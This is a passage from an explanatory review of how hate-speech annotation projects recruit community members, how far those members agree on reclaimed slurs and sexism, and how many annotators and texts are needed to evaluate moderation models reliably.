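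The written explanations suggest that the conversation did more than inflate scores. In a sample of 24 participants, the share of explanations that drew on the writer's own position rose from 21% to 51%. Some people used their experience to argue that a post was harmless. There are still signs that some people were performing for the researchers. Two of the 12 sampled participants who had the conversation ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence.

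The posts were deliberately hard to judge. Besides dividing readers by experience, they had to sound like ordinary opinion, contain no slurs and echo exclusionary rhetoric. A typical one reads, "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." The researchers therefore treat the conversation's effect as an upper limit on what to expect from ordinary posts. The selection also makes the screening result more surprising, because experience should matter most on posts like these. That result provides little evidence about slurs or dialect, where members know what words mean and outsiders may not.

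### Informing outsiders instead

If the main problem is unfamiliar vocabulary, a project could explain the words to outsiders instead of searching for members. Reyero Lobo, Daga, Alani and Fernandez (2024) tested this with annotators from inside and outside the groups that the texts targeted. When they added background on the meaning of hate speech terms to the texts, agreement between members and outsiders rose by up to 11.3% on average, and the outsiders' labels moved closer to the members'.

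The improvement is useful but probably modest. If 11.3% is a relative increase, an agreement score of 0.40 would rise to about 0.45. Better agreement also doesn't show how much of the original gap between the groups remained.

Reyero Lobo, Daga and Alani's earlier paper, *Supporting Online Toxicity Detection with Knowledge Graphs*, gave three possible reasons why annotators struggle to agree on what is toxic and whom it targets: bias, subjectivity and unfamiliar terms. Background information mainly helps with unfamiliar terms. It should work well for a coded insult with a stable meaning, because an annotator who knows the code can spot it. It can't help much with the post about a recognisable hometown, because every word in it is familiar. A glossary can list both meanings of a reclaimed slur, but annotators can't use it to tell which one a particular writer intended.

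Somebody also has to write and update the glossary, which for community slang means asking members. The approach still makes better use of a small number of members, since one explanation can help with thousands of posts.

### Annotators who belong to several groups

Many annotation forms assume that a post attacks one group. In *DisCGen* (2023), a project on replies to hate speech, two annotators recorded the target of each hateful post and agreed well (kappa 0.83). They disagreed only on posts with several targets. One labelled a post attacking Black women "POC" (people of colour), and the other labelled it "WOMEN". A project that chose annotators by these labels could send the post to Black men or White women and never ask a Black woman.

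Posts that contain more than one slur may be unusually hostile. In Chance and colleagues' collection of 300 posts, 25 contained more than one of the three slurs studied. Annotators called these posts derogatory 75% of the time, compared with 59% for the whole collection.

Goyal and colleagues placed annotators with more than one relevant identity in only one pool. A Black lesbian could join the African American pool or the LGBTQ pool, but not both. This kept the same person's ratings from counting twice. They also asked the contractor to limit the share of people with both identities in each pool to one and a half times the national rate, so at most 20.1% of the LGBTQ pool would be African American and at most 6.75% of the African American pool would be LGBTQ.

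With five annotators per comment from each pool, Black LGBTQ people would rarely have decided a label. Even at these limits, and assuming random assignment, they would have been the majority of annotators on about 6% of comments in the LGBTQ pool and 0.3% in the African American pool. Suppose 80% of them consider a post harmful, compared with 40% of everyone else in both pools. Then 43% of the African American pool and 48% of the LGBTQ pool would call it harmful, and a researcher could not tell from either figure that 80% of Black LGBTQ people did.

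*Centering the Margins* (Raman, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) found a similar problem in how researchers report model errors, though it studied the people mentioned in comments rather than the annotators. The researchers took 20,589 comments labelled for 24 identities and used a program to pick out the 5% with the most unusual combinations. These comments mentioned an average of 3.7 identities, compared with 1.53 for the rest. Perspective's squared error in scoring identity attacks was 70.4% higher on them, which means a typical error of about 0.22 instead of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

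Reporting one error rate per group would obscure errors on comments about people who belong to several groups. A comment about a Black bisexual woman, for example, would count towards three averages, each dominated by other comments. Checking every combination separately is hardly practical, since 24 identities make 276 pairs and 2,024 triples, most of them with very few comments.

The 70.4% gap does not isolate the effect of having several identities, because some comments were unusual for mentioning a single rare group. More than half of those that mentioned Hinduism fell into the unusual 5%. The unusual comments also contained more identity attacks, which alone raises the error, because a model can score most harmless comments almost correctly by giving them a number near zero. For general toxicity, the gap was 35.6% for Perspective and 14% for a second model, and it was slightly reversed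 for a third.

For annotators, the problem is easier to fix if a project focuses on one combination of identities. Goyal and colleagues' design would need a fourth pool of people who are both African American and LGBTQ, with the existing African American and LGBTQ pools limited to people who have only one of those identities. Researchers would have to recruit the fourth pool deliberately, because only about one American in 166 would qualify at the population rates Goyal and colleagues used, assuming the two identities are independent.

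## How far do members of one community agree with each other?

How much members of a community agree depends heavily on what they are asked. They tend to agree on what a word means, and they agree fairly well when they all apply a detailed definition of harm. They agree much less when researchers ask for their own view on whether a website should act against a post. Chance and colleagues found the lowest agreement, using community members' labels for posts containing three slurs.

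### Little agreement on what to report

Chance and colleagues recruited annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in Machine Learning, three organisations for people who work in AI. Of the 21 people who finished the task, six labelled posts containing the n-word, six labelled posts containing an anti-gay slur and nine labelled posts containing a sexist slur. Each person labelled 100 posts. They received no training and were instructed to answer from their own experience, not as representatives of a community.

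The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for the main questions. In the last two questions, annotators said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech, first if its author belonged to the community and then if the author did not.

| Question | N-word | Anti-gay slur | Sexist slur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Whom is the slur aimed at? | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
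| Which kind of reclamation is it, if any? | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Report it, if the author is ingroup? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it, if the author is outgroup? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

No value is above 0.33, and researchers usually call agreement high only from about 0.80. Chance and colleagues conclude that agreement on reporting was marginally higher for ingroup authors (0.18 on average, against 0.15 for outgroup authors), but this is true only of the n-word. For the other two slurs, annotators agreed more about outgroup authors.

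Alpha can be converted into the percentage of posts on which two annotators agree. Annotators wanted to report 24% of n-word posts by ingroup authors, so two people answering at random at that rate would disagree 37% of the time. An alpha of 0.17 means that actual pairs disagreed 83% as often, or about 30% of the time. By the same calculation, pairs agreed on 61–70% of posts by ingroup authors and 47–63% of posts by outgroup authors. The 47% is for the n-word and is slightly below the 50% expected if both annotators tossed coins.

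An alpha below zero can arise when annotators follow different general rules. If three of the six would report every outsider who uses the n-word and the other three would report none, 40% of annotator pairs would agree on each post and alpha would be −0.20. The researchers interviewed two of the n-word annotators, and both thought that only Black people should use the word, which fits the first rule. Each annotator's reporting rate would show how far different rules explain the result, but Chance and colleagues don't give those rates.

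The question about reclamation asked annotators to distinguish uses that express pride from uses that express camaraderie. Some found this hard, but it was not the main source of disagreement. When the researchers merged the two kinds of use, alpha was still only 0.10 for the anti-gay slur and 0.21 for the sexist slur, and it fell to −0.03 for the n-word. Even with the two kinds merged, all the annotators gave the same answer on only 11–13% of posts.

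### How the annotators explained their answers

Chance and colleagues interviewed seven of the annotators: two for the n-word, three for the anti-gay slur and two for the sexist slur. Their accounts suggest several reasons why people in one community read the same post differently.

Many of the differences came from where people grew up. The two annotators who labelled the sexist slur first encountered it as an insult, and came across reclaimed uses later, at college and on social media. One said that in some countries outside the United States people use it more openly to keep women in their place. They also thought younger speakers reclaim it more often than older ones. One annotator for the anti-gay slur found the English word more "chic" than the slurs in their own language, and thought almost any word could do harm if the speaker meant it to.

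Other differences came from the background knowledge needed to understand a post. One post said that women "want a lemonade moment so bad". An annotator and one of the researchers gave it opposite labels because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé, who released the album *Lemonade* in 2016, and the other thought it was nonsense. An annotator of posts containing the n-word pointed out that the "-er" spelling signals malice more strongly than the "-a" spelling.

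The wording of the reporting question may have added to the disagreement. One interviewee distrusted automated moderation after Facebook Marketplace removed an account with the word "trans" in its profile. Someone with that experience might find a post hateful and still not want a program to report it. But the annotators agreed only slightly more on whether a slur was derogatory than on whether to report an ingroup author, so distrust of moderation can't be the whole explanation.

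### Perspective API and a divided community

For each post, Chance and colleagues then compared Perspective's score for identity attack with the share of annotators who would report the post. If Perspective gives a post 0.8 and half the annotators would report it, the distance is 0.3. The table shows the average distance for Perspective and an estimate of the average distance for a program that gives every post the same score, equal to the annotators' average reporting rate. The estimate uses the published alphas and label counts, which together determine how widely the share of annotators who would report a post varies from post to post.

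| Slur | Assumed author | Perspective | Same score for every post (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-word | Ingroup | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| N-word | Outgroup | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Anti-gay slur | Ingroup | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Anti-gay slur | Outgroup | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Sexist slur | Ingroup | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Sexist slur | Outgroup | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The researchers conclude that Perspective scores posts as if outsiders had written them. The 0.42 for the n-word supports this. Perspective scored every n-word post at 0.40 or higher, although the annotators would have reported fewer than a quarter of those by Black authors.

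The 0.14 is weaker evidence of agreement between Perspective and the annotators than it looks. The annotators hardly agreed on which outsiders' posts to report. For most posts, about half of them objected, so a program that always answered "about a half" would have come equally close. Perspective seems to do better than a constant score only for the sexist slur, and not by much. The comparison slightly favours the constant score, because that score is chosen with hindsight.

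When annotators disagree this much, a model's measured performance also depends on the rule for combining their answers. On a related measure, Perspective's distance from the annotators on n-word posts by ingroup authors was 0.74 when the rule required a majority to object and 0.27 when it required only one objection.

### Why did another study find high agreement?

Dorn and colleagues, who built QueerReclaimLex, reported a kappa of 0.76 among their six transgender and non-binary annotators. It was 0.80 when the annotators assumed an ingroup author and 0.60 when they assumed an outgroup author. This seems at first to contradict the results for the anti-gay slur, which come from a similar community.

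Part of the gap seems to come from how the score was calculated. The annotators gave the same answer 76.7% of the time, which would give a kappa of 0.76 only if chance agreement were about 3%. But they chose between "harmful", "not harmful" and "uncertain", and two people who use three options in similar proportions agree by chance at least a third of the time. Ordinary kappa could therefore be no higher than about 0.65, and it would be lower if most answers were the same, as they were for ingroup authors. With 15.5% of answers "harmful" and perhaps 10% "uncertain", 83% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.59.

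A weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when one annotator is uncertain and the other is not, could produce the published values, but Dorn and colleagues mention only Cohen's kappa.

The raw percentages are closer together:

| Assumed author | Dorn and colleagues | Chance and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ingroup | 83% | 61–70% |
| Outgroup | 69.5% | 47–63% |

A real difference remains, and it is larger than the percentages suggest because Dorn and colleagues' annotators had three options instead of two. The most likely cause is that Dorn and colleagues gave annotators a definition of harm with eleven criteria, while Chance and colleagues asked for personal reactions. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, giving annotators detailed guidelines instead of only a short definition raised kappa from 0.15 to 0.78 on the same tweets.

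The definition may also explain why Dorn and colleagues' annotators agreed more about posts by ingroup authors. Only two of the eleven criteria could make such a post harmful, so "not harmful" was nearly always the safe answer. Dorn and colleagues instead think annotators agreed more because ingroup uses of slurs are less controversial. Chance and colleagues, who used no such definition, found the same pattern for only one slur in three.

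The choice of posts probably affects agreement too. QueerReclaimLex contains eight versions of each sentence, so an annotator could settle on one reading and repeat it. Chance and colleagues used more varied posts, including hostile ones, posts from existing hate speech collections, and some in which the anti-gay slur was British slang for a cigarette.

Dorn and colleagues also removed 88 posts that one annotator had called harmful and the other harmless. They don't say whether they removed them before or after measuring agreement. If they did so before, the annotators might have agreed on only about 69% of the full collection, which would make the gap smaller but not eliminate it.

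The other differences between the studies explain little. Unanimity is more likely with two annotators per post than with six or nine, but kappa and alpha both measure agreement between pairs, which extra annotators don't lower. Alpha and ordinary kappa give nearly the same result when annotators use the options at similar rates. Both teams recruited through Queer in AI, so recruitment can't explain much either. A direct test of the eleven criteria would have one group of annotators label the same posts with and without them.

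### The question can matter more than the community

The same group of annotators can also agree more on some labels than on others. In the emotion study by Dorn and colleagues, the AAVE speakers agreed most on anger (kappa 0.71), followed by joy (0.50) and disgust (0.48). There were only three speakers, so one unusual person could have moved all the scores, but the same people evidently agreed much more on anger than on disgust.

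Questions about meaning can produce very high agreement. For *SLAyiNG*, three of the researchers rated how well 25 examples matched the queer sense of a slang term, and reached an alpha of 0.88. Many of the terms, such as "mother" and "read", also have an everyday sense, and the two are sometimes easy to tell apart. The researchers don't say whether they belong to the community. Still, agreement was much higher than on the reporting question. People can agree that a word is a reclaimed slur in a given sentence but disagree about whether anyone should be allowed to post it.

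### Sexism in three Arabic dialects

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, measured agreement on a much larger scale. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not. All nine annotators worked from a definition and a list of examples.

| | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan |
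|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| All three annotators agreed | 62.2% | 70.5% | 65.2% |
| Comments each annotator called sexist | 37–49% | 32–36% | 33–55% |

Agreement was well above what Chance and colleagues found, as one would expect with written guidelines, but the annotators still disagreed on about a third of the comments. These figures can't be used to rank the three dialects, because each group labelled different comments.

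The annotators share the commenters' dialect, but most don't belong to the group that sexism targets. Each dialect's trio had two men and one woman, so the men could outvote her on any comment. With only one woman per dialect, nobody can separate the effect of her gender from that of her personal views.

How the annotators were selected may also have raised agreement. In a first pilot, Bazaid and Zubiaga accepted anyone who lived in the right country, and some annotators' labels differed markedly from the rest. They then required annotators to be citizens who were born in the country and still lived there. This rule makes sense if the aim is to capture local norms, but it excludes migrants and people living abroad, who might also consider the dialect theirs.

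### Slips

Some disagreement is noise, the slips and passing changes of mind that show up when the same person labels a post twice. Bazaid and Zubiaga repeated 96 comments in later sessions, and annotators repeated their earlier label 93.4% of the time. Two people with identical views who were this consistent would disagree on about 7% of comments. Pairs of annotators actually disagreed on about 23%, so noise explains less than a third of the disagreement. Its true share could be somewhat higher if annotators remembered their earlier answers.

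Chance and colleagues argue that the disagreement among their annotators was not noise, but nobody labelled the same post twice, so the study could not measure how consistent each annotator was. On the disputed question of ingroup authors, pairs of annotators disagreed 30–39% of the time. If the annotators were as consistent as Bazaid and Zubiaga's, slips would account for about 7 percentage points of that disagreement. If they were only as consistent as the Civil Comments annotators, who departed from their usual answer 12% of the time, slips would account for about 21 points, more than half. The interviews show that real differences exist, but not how much of the low alpha they explain.

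If annotators disagree mainly because they make mistakes, each post has a single correct label, and a majority vote is a good way to find it. Clearer instructions and a second look at disputed posts would also help.

### Missing context

Annotators may also disagree because they imagine different situations behind the same words. In Chance and colleagues' data, changing the assumed author raised the share of answers in favour of reporting from 24% to 54% for the n-word, from 29% to 56% for the anti-gay slur and from 41% to 56% for the sexist slur. If researchers had not specified the author, some annotators would have pictured a friend and others a stranger, and they would have seemed to disagree about harm.

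Annotators still disagreed after the researchers had fixed the author's identity. They didn't know whom the author was talking to, what had come before, or whether the line was a lyric. Researchers could test whether this matters by showing annotators the rest of the conversation and seeing whether their labels converge. The labels might not, since extra context can also reveal that people disagree about the rule.

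When missing context would settle a disagreement between annotators, the majority label reflects only the more common guess about that context. Researchers can instead store a separate reference label for each possible context, as both slur studies did for different possible authors. A post whose meaning nobody can determine should not count for or against a model that is given only the text.

### Real division

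Annotators who understand a post in the same way may still want it handled differently. The Moroccan figures are one example. The strictest annotator called 55% of comments sexist and the most lenient 33%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 22% of comments, even if they would have ranked them all identically from least to most sexist. All nine annotators did well on a hidden set of clear cases, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The Egyptian annotators, by contrast, called nearly the same number of comments sexist but still split on 30% of them, so they differed over which comments were sexist rather than how strict to be.

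*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports similar disagreement about severity in HateXplain, whose annotators were not chosen for their identity. They disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. On 43% of 950 disputed test posts, they disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or merely offensive. The study takes this as evidence that people draw the line in different places. That may be right, but carelessness could produce the same pattern, because careless annotators would also make most of their mistakes on borderline posts.

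When annotators genuinely disagree, a majority vote records only which side had more people on the panel. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 19 comments making derogatory generalisations about women that the majority had labelled "not sexist". One of the three annotators had labelled 14 of them sexist. Models that flagged those comments were marked wrong, even though they agreed with that annotator.

The alternative depends on what the labels are for. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* recommends precise rules for a moderation system, which has to reach one decision per post. Such rules raise agreement by settling the disputed question in advance.

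A project that wants the community's own view should use the share of members who object as its reference label, and keep the individual labels. Researchers can then report a model's errors separately for posts on which members agree and disagree. Bazaid and Zubiaga did this for two Arabic classifiers and for GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model. The three were wrong on 9–23% of the comments on which the annotators were unanimous, and on 30–45% of the rest. On the disputed comments, one annotator in three disagrees with the majority by definition, so a model with an error rate of about 33% does as well as a typical annotator. Errors on the unanimous comments are much more serious, because there the model disagrees with every annotator.

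## How many community annotators are needed?

The number of annotators needed depends on what the labels are for. A handful of annotators can show that a model misreads a community's language, but estimating what the community thinks of a single post takes about a hundred.

When Dorn and colleagues built QueerReclaimLex, a collection of reclaimed slurs, they held that members of the targeted group decide whether a use of a slur is derogatory. They left open how many members, or what share, must object before a use counts as harmful, a question they took from a 2013 paper by the philosophers Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore. They hoped to repeat the work with more annotators, partly to learn how many people such a test requires.

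A rule for when a post counts as harmful should specify what proportion of the community must object, not how many objections are needed. Suppose 10% of a community objects to a post, and a single objection is enough to label it harmful. A panel of two will label it harmful 19% of the time, a panel of six 47%, and a panel of twenty 88%. Hiring more annotators would make the community look stricter even though nobody had changed their mind. A rule such as "harmful if more than half of the community objects" avoids this. Researchers can't use statistics to choose the proportion, but once it is chosen, they can work out how many annotators they need to apply the rule.

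### Labels, people and texts

A project has to choose how many labels each text gets, how many different people supply them, and how many texts to include. A large number of one can't make up for a small number of another. More labels per text make each text's result depend less on which members judged it. More people make the overall results depend less on whom the project recruited, and more texts make them depend less on which texts it picked.

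The studies discussed so far made very different choices:

| Study | Different people | Community labels per text | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed LGBTQ slurs (Dorn and colleagues) | 6 | 2 | 872 |
| Emotions in AAVE | 3 AAVE speakers | 1 or 2 on AAVE tweets | 875, about half in AAVE |
| N-word (Chance and colleagues) | 6 | 6 | 100 |
| Anti-gay slur (same study) | 6 | 6 | 100 |
| Sexist slur (same study) | 9 | 9 | 100 |
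| Sexism in Arabic, each dialect | 3 | 3 | about 2,240 |
| Anti-trans videos on TikTok | 2 | 1, or 2 on a sample of 50 | 300 |
| *ModelCitizens* | 828, including outgroup annotators | 3 | 6,822 |

These numbers are normal for the field. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that most projects that divide texts among a pool of annotators give each text to two people. Among projects where every annotator labels every text, the largest panel had seven people. Thirteen datasets used only one annotator per text for at least one stage.

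A large number of labels can come from only a few people. Dorn and colleagues collected 1,744 judgements for each assumed author from six people, who each labelled about 290 posts. With the same number of judgements, 16 people could each have labelled all 109 sentences in a single version. That design would have given much more evidence of how the community reads each sentence, but none of how the choice of slur changes the reading, which the eight versions were meant to test.

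### Random recruitment misses small groups

If a project recruits annotators at random from the whole population, most of its panels will include nobody from a small group. When a group makes up a share p of the population, the chance that a panel of k people includes no member is (1 − p)^k. LGBTQ people were 4.5% of the US population in the figures that Goyal and colleagues used, so a panel of five would include none of them about 79% of the time (0.955^5).

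| Group | Share of population | Panels of five with no member | Annotators for a 95% chance of at least one member |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 13.4% | 49% | 21 |
| LGBTQ | 4.5% | 79% | 66 |
| Both (if independent) | 0.6% | 97% | 496 |

One annotator from a marginalised group is rarely enough. A project that recruits at random would need a panel of 138 people to have a 95% chance of including at least three LGBTQ annotators, whereas one that recruits by identity needs to find only three people.

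A simulation in *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) shows how this affects the labels. NUTMEG is a statistical method that estimates a separate correct label for each group of annotators and gives less weight to people who seem careless. The researchers tested it on simulated data, with 150 annotators and 500 texts, so they knew the right answers. The majority and the minority disagreed on 20% of the texts, and on average annotators ignored their group's view and answered at random 10% of the time.

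When the minority made up 30% of the annotators, five labels per text were enough to recover its view on 92% of texts. When it made up 10%, 15 labels per text did not reach that accuracy. Most of this difference follows from the formula above. With a 30% minority, 17% of five-person panels include no minority annotator, while a 10% minority needs 17-person panels to bring that share down to 17%.

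NUTMEG's 92% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the two groups agreed on 80% of the texts. Using the majority's label every time would have been right for the minority on that 80%. The 92% guarantees only that NUTMEG recovered the minority's view on at least 60% of the disputed texts, which are the ones that matter.

Careless answers had a fairly small effect in a related simulation by Ivey and colleagues. With a 20% minority and five labels per text, raising the share of random answers from zero to 25% reduced accuracy for the minority by about 4% on average. Much of the difficulty comes from texts with very few minority annotators. If a text has only one, the method can't easily distinguish a real difference of opinion from a mistake.

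These simulations assume that all members of a group share one view of each text, and NUTMEG treats any departure from the group's label as an error. Members of real communities disagree, as the low agreement scores for reclaimed slurs show, so a real project would need more members per text than the simulations suggest. Ivey and colleagues' main advice still holds, which is to make sure that each group has enough annotators on each text rather than just raise the total.

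### Labels per text

Once a project has recruited members, it has to decide how many should label each text. A common starting point is the reliability of a single annotator, which is the share of the variation in one person's labels that reflects real differences between texts. The rest is noise. Averaging the labels of k people leaves the real differences alone and divides the noise by k, which gives the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of the average:

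reliability of k annotators = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one annotator. A result of 0.8 means that if the project recruited a second panel of the same size from the same community, the two panels' average labels would have a correlation of about 0.8 across the texts. Many researchers regard that as good enough. Solving the formula for k shows how many annotators it takes:

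| Source of the estimate | Reliability of one annotator | Reliability with the panel used | Annotators for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-word, report if ingroup author | 0.17 | 0.55 (six people) | 20 |
| *ModelCitizens*, posts about Black or Asian people | 0.32 | 0.59 (three people) | 9 |
| QueerReclaimLex, outgroup author | 0.60 | 0.75 (two people) | 3 |

None of the three panels reaches 0.8. The estimates are rough because they use published agreement scores (Krippendorff's alpha in the first two rows and Cohen's kappa in the third) as approximations of r. The ModelCitizens score also seems to combine ingroup and outgroup annotators, so agreement among ingroup annotators alone may be higher or lower. The kappa of 0.60 is probably too high, given how often the annotators agreed. If it were 0.40, six annotators would be needed instead of three.

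The formula also assumes that members share one underlying view, which each person reports with some independent error. Suppose half the community judges a slur by the speaker's intention and the other half objects to the word itself. The average of 20 labels would be stable, but it would be a compromise that neither half holds. When agreement is zero or negative, as it was for the n-word with an outgroup author (−0.06), the formula has no solution. Adding annotators wouldn't produce a dependable ranking of those posts from least to most objectionable, because members showed no sign of ranking them alike.

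Reliability describes a whole collection of texts, but researchers may also want to know what share of the community objects to a single post. If three of six annotators object, the best estimate is half, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 6) = 0.20. An exact 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 88%. An evenly split panel of six is therefore compatible with a community that overwhelmingly accepts the post or one that overwhelmingly rejects it.

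A majority vote is less demanding, since it only has to show which side is larger. Whether it succeeds depends on how divided the community is. The table shows how often the majority of a randomly chosen panel would match the majority of its community.

| Community members who agree | 1 annotator | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99% |
| 75% | 75% | 84% | 90% | 95% |
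| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |

Three annotators are enough for a post that nine in ten members read the same way. For a post that divides the community 60 to 40, a panel would need about 65 people for its majority to match the community's 95% of the time. Few projects could afford that for every post, and it would seldom be worth the money, because a model that gives the minority's answer isn't clearly wrong when 40% of members agree with it.

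A sensible compromise is to collect three labels for every text, then more for those on which the annotators disagree. In the study of sexism in Arabic comments, all three annotators agreed on roughly two-thirds of the comments. With 1,000 texts and the same level of agreement, adding six labels to each disputed text would take about 5,000 labels in all, compared with 9,000 for nine labels on every text. This approach would miss some divided texts, because three annotators will all agree 28% of the time on a text that splits the community 60–40.

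### The number of different people

Labelling more texts can't correct for an unusual set of annotators. Some people object more readily than others, whatever they are reading. If a project happens to recruit three lenient people, a model will seem to flag too many harmless posts, and this error won't shrink as the three label more posts.

Suppose a model's measured false positive rate depends on whose labels the researchers use, and that it varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.10, or 10 percentage points. With three people, the error from this source is 0.10 / √3 = 0.06, however many texts they label. The choice of texts adds an error of its own. If the true false positive rate is 30%, the two combine roughly as follows:

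total error = √(0.10² / people + 0.3 × 0.7 / texts)

| Different people | 100 harmless texts | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.4 points | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Three people who label 10,000 texts give a less precise result than 25 people who divide 100 texts between them. Beyond about 1,000 texts, a small team gains almost no precision from labelling more. The calculation assumes that the annotators divide the work evenly, so a project where one of 25 annotators does most of the labelling is closer to the first row than the third.

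The figure of 10 points is an assumption, but it seems plausible given the Arabic data. The three Moroccan annotators called between 33% and 55% of comments sexist, which implies a standard deviation of about 13 points. The Saudi figures imply about 7 points and the Egyptian ones about 2. These estimates are rough because each comes from only three people. They also measure how much annotators differ in how often they apply a label, which isn't quite the same as how far each person's labels would move a model's false positive rate.

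A project can replace the assumption with a pilot study in which several members label the same texts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, course material on evaluating AI systems, describes a method for this called generalizability theory. Researchers estimate how much of the variation in labels comes from the texts and how much from the annotators, and choose how many of each they need to reach a target reliability.

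An error of 6 points is small compared with some of the failures found using community labels. The emotion classifier SpanEmo had a false positive rate for anger that was 35 points higher on AAVE tweets, which three AAVE speakers had labelled, than on other tweets. If annotators differ as much as assumed here, the error on that gap would be about 6.5 points. Three speakers were therefore enough to show a large gap, provided that they were not all unusual in the same way, but too few to show that a new version had reduced it from 35 points to 30.

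### Comparing two models

A team at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology has studied how many labels are needed to tell which of two models is better. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even five to ten labels per text were too few for many common measures. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) examined how to balance the number of texts against the number of annotators per text when the total number of labels is fixed. They trace the usual three to five labels per text to a 2008 paper on collecting training data, which can tolerate noisier labels than test data can.

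The researchers used a simulation because hardly any real dataset has enough labels per text. The simulation first imitates the answers of human annotators in one of five existing datasets. It then creates model A, whose answers follow exactly the same pattern as the humans', and model B, which is the same except that a fixed part of its behaviour is random. Model A is better by design, so a good test should detect this. The researchers repeated the comparison 1,000 times for each combination of texts and labels, and counted a design as adequate if the difference was statistically significant.

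For every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough to separate the models on at least one measure. The designs that needed the fewest labels almost always had more than ten per text. At that rate, 1,000 labels cover fewer than 100 texts, whereas the usual practice is to collect a few labels on each of thousands of texts.

How many annotators are needed depends heavily on how researchers score the models. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) say it is usually better to add texts when the score is accuracy, meaning how often a model matches the majority label, but better to add annotators when the score measures how closely a model matches the range of human opinion.

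Accuracy uses only the majority label. On a clear text, three annotators will almost always find the right majority, so adding a fourth helps little, while labelling another text gives the models another chance to differ. A metric based on the range of opinion compares the model's output with the share of annotators who object, which a small panel estimates poorly. If half the community objects to a post, a perfect program outputs 0.5. Three annotators can only produce shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the program will seem to be wrong by 0.25 on average. This apparent error falls to 0.16 with six annotators, 0.09 with 20 and 0.04 with 100.

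Perspective's average distance from community members' wishes about n-word posts by outgroup authors was 0.14. A program with perfect knowledge of an evenly divided community would have done no better, so a panel of six could not have shown that any other model was an improvement.

### What changes when the same people label many texts

The first two studies in this series treated every label as if it came from a new person. In practice, the same annotators label many texts and bring their habits to each one. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeated the analysis with real annotators' labels and tracked who gave each one.

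Their most useful data came from DICES, a collection of 350 conversations with chatbots. All 123 annotators judged the safety of every conversation, which is very rare. The second dataset, Toxicity, has 107,620 social media comments with five labels each, and annotators labelled them in batches of 20. The table below shows the smallest number of labels that separated the two models when 30% of model B's answers were disturbed, with the best number of labels per text in brackets. "Distance" is the average gap between the model's distribution of answers and the annotators'.

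| Dataset and measure | Annotators not tracked | Annotators tracked |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, distance | 1,000 (40 per text) | 1,000 (100 per text) |
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) |
| Toxicity, distance | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |

Accounting for which annotator gave each label made the evidence weaker in each case, even where the number of labels stayed the same. Treating one person's many labels as independent overstates how much evidence a dataset contains. For accuracy on the Toxicity data, the researchers needed five times as many labels once they accounted for who gave them.

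The best number of labels per text ranges from one to 100, but neither extreme is a good guide for a community project. The best number for DICES could be higher than 100, because the researchers tested nothing larger. It could also be lower, because the calculation relies on 1,000 simulated runs and several numbers of annotators may do about equally well.

The single label for Toxicity may reflect a shortage of real annotators. Each comment had labels from only five people, so the simulation had to reuse those labels to create larger panels. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES down to five annotators to check this, the results looked much like those for Toxicity, which suggests that the small pool was at least partly responsible. Accuracy on the full DICES data worked best with 40 labels per conversation, so Korn and Welty's rule that accuracy calls for more texts cannot be relied on for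 every dataset.

The required numbers also grow quickly as the models become more alike. With annotators tracked, separating the models by distance on DICES took 1,000 labels when the researchers disturbed 30% of model B's answers and 2,500 when they disturbed 20%. At 20%, accuracy could not separate the models even with 50,000 labels. Two competing moderation systems may well differ by less than these models did.

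Three features of these simulations limit what we can conclude from them about community annotation. The first is that model B's errors fall at random across all the texts. At 100 labels per conversation, 1,000 labels cover only ten conversations, but any ten would reveal these errors. Real classifiers fail on particular kinds of text, such as reclaimed slurs or dialect grammar, and ten posts could easily include none of them. Researchers who follow the advice to use fewer texts still need enough to cover each kind of language they care about.

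Each simulated model in the 2025 study also gives as many answers to a text as there are annotators, and those answers vary, whereas Perspective gives each text one fixed score. With Perspective, extra annotators still make the human ratings more precise, but there is no variation in the model's score for them to reduce, so the best balance between texts and annotators may be different.

The simulations draw on one general pool of annotators, and Pandita and colleagues leave comparing communities for future work. Researchers who want a separate score for each group will probably need the recommended number of labels from each one, since ten labels per text from a mixed panel might include only one from a Black annotator.

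### Do small samples suffice?

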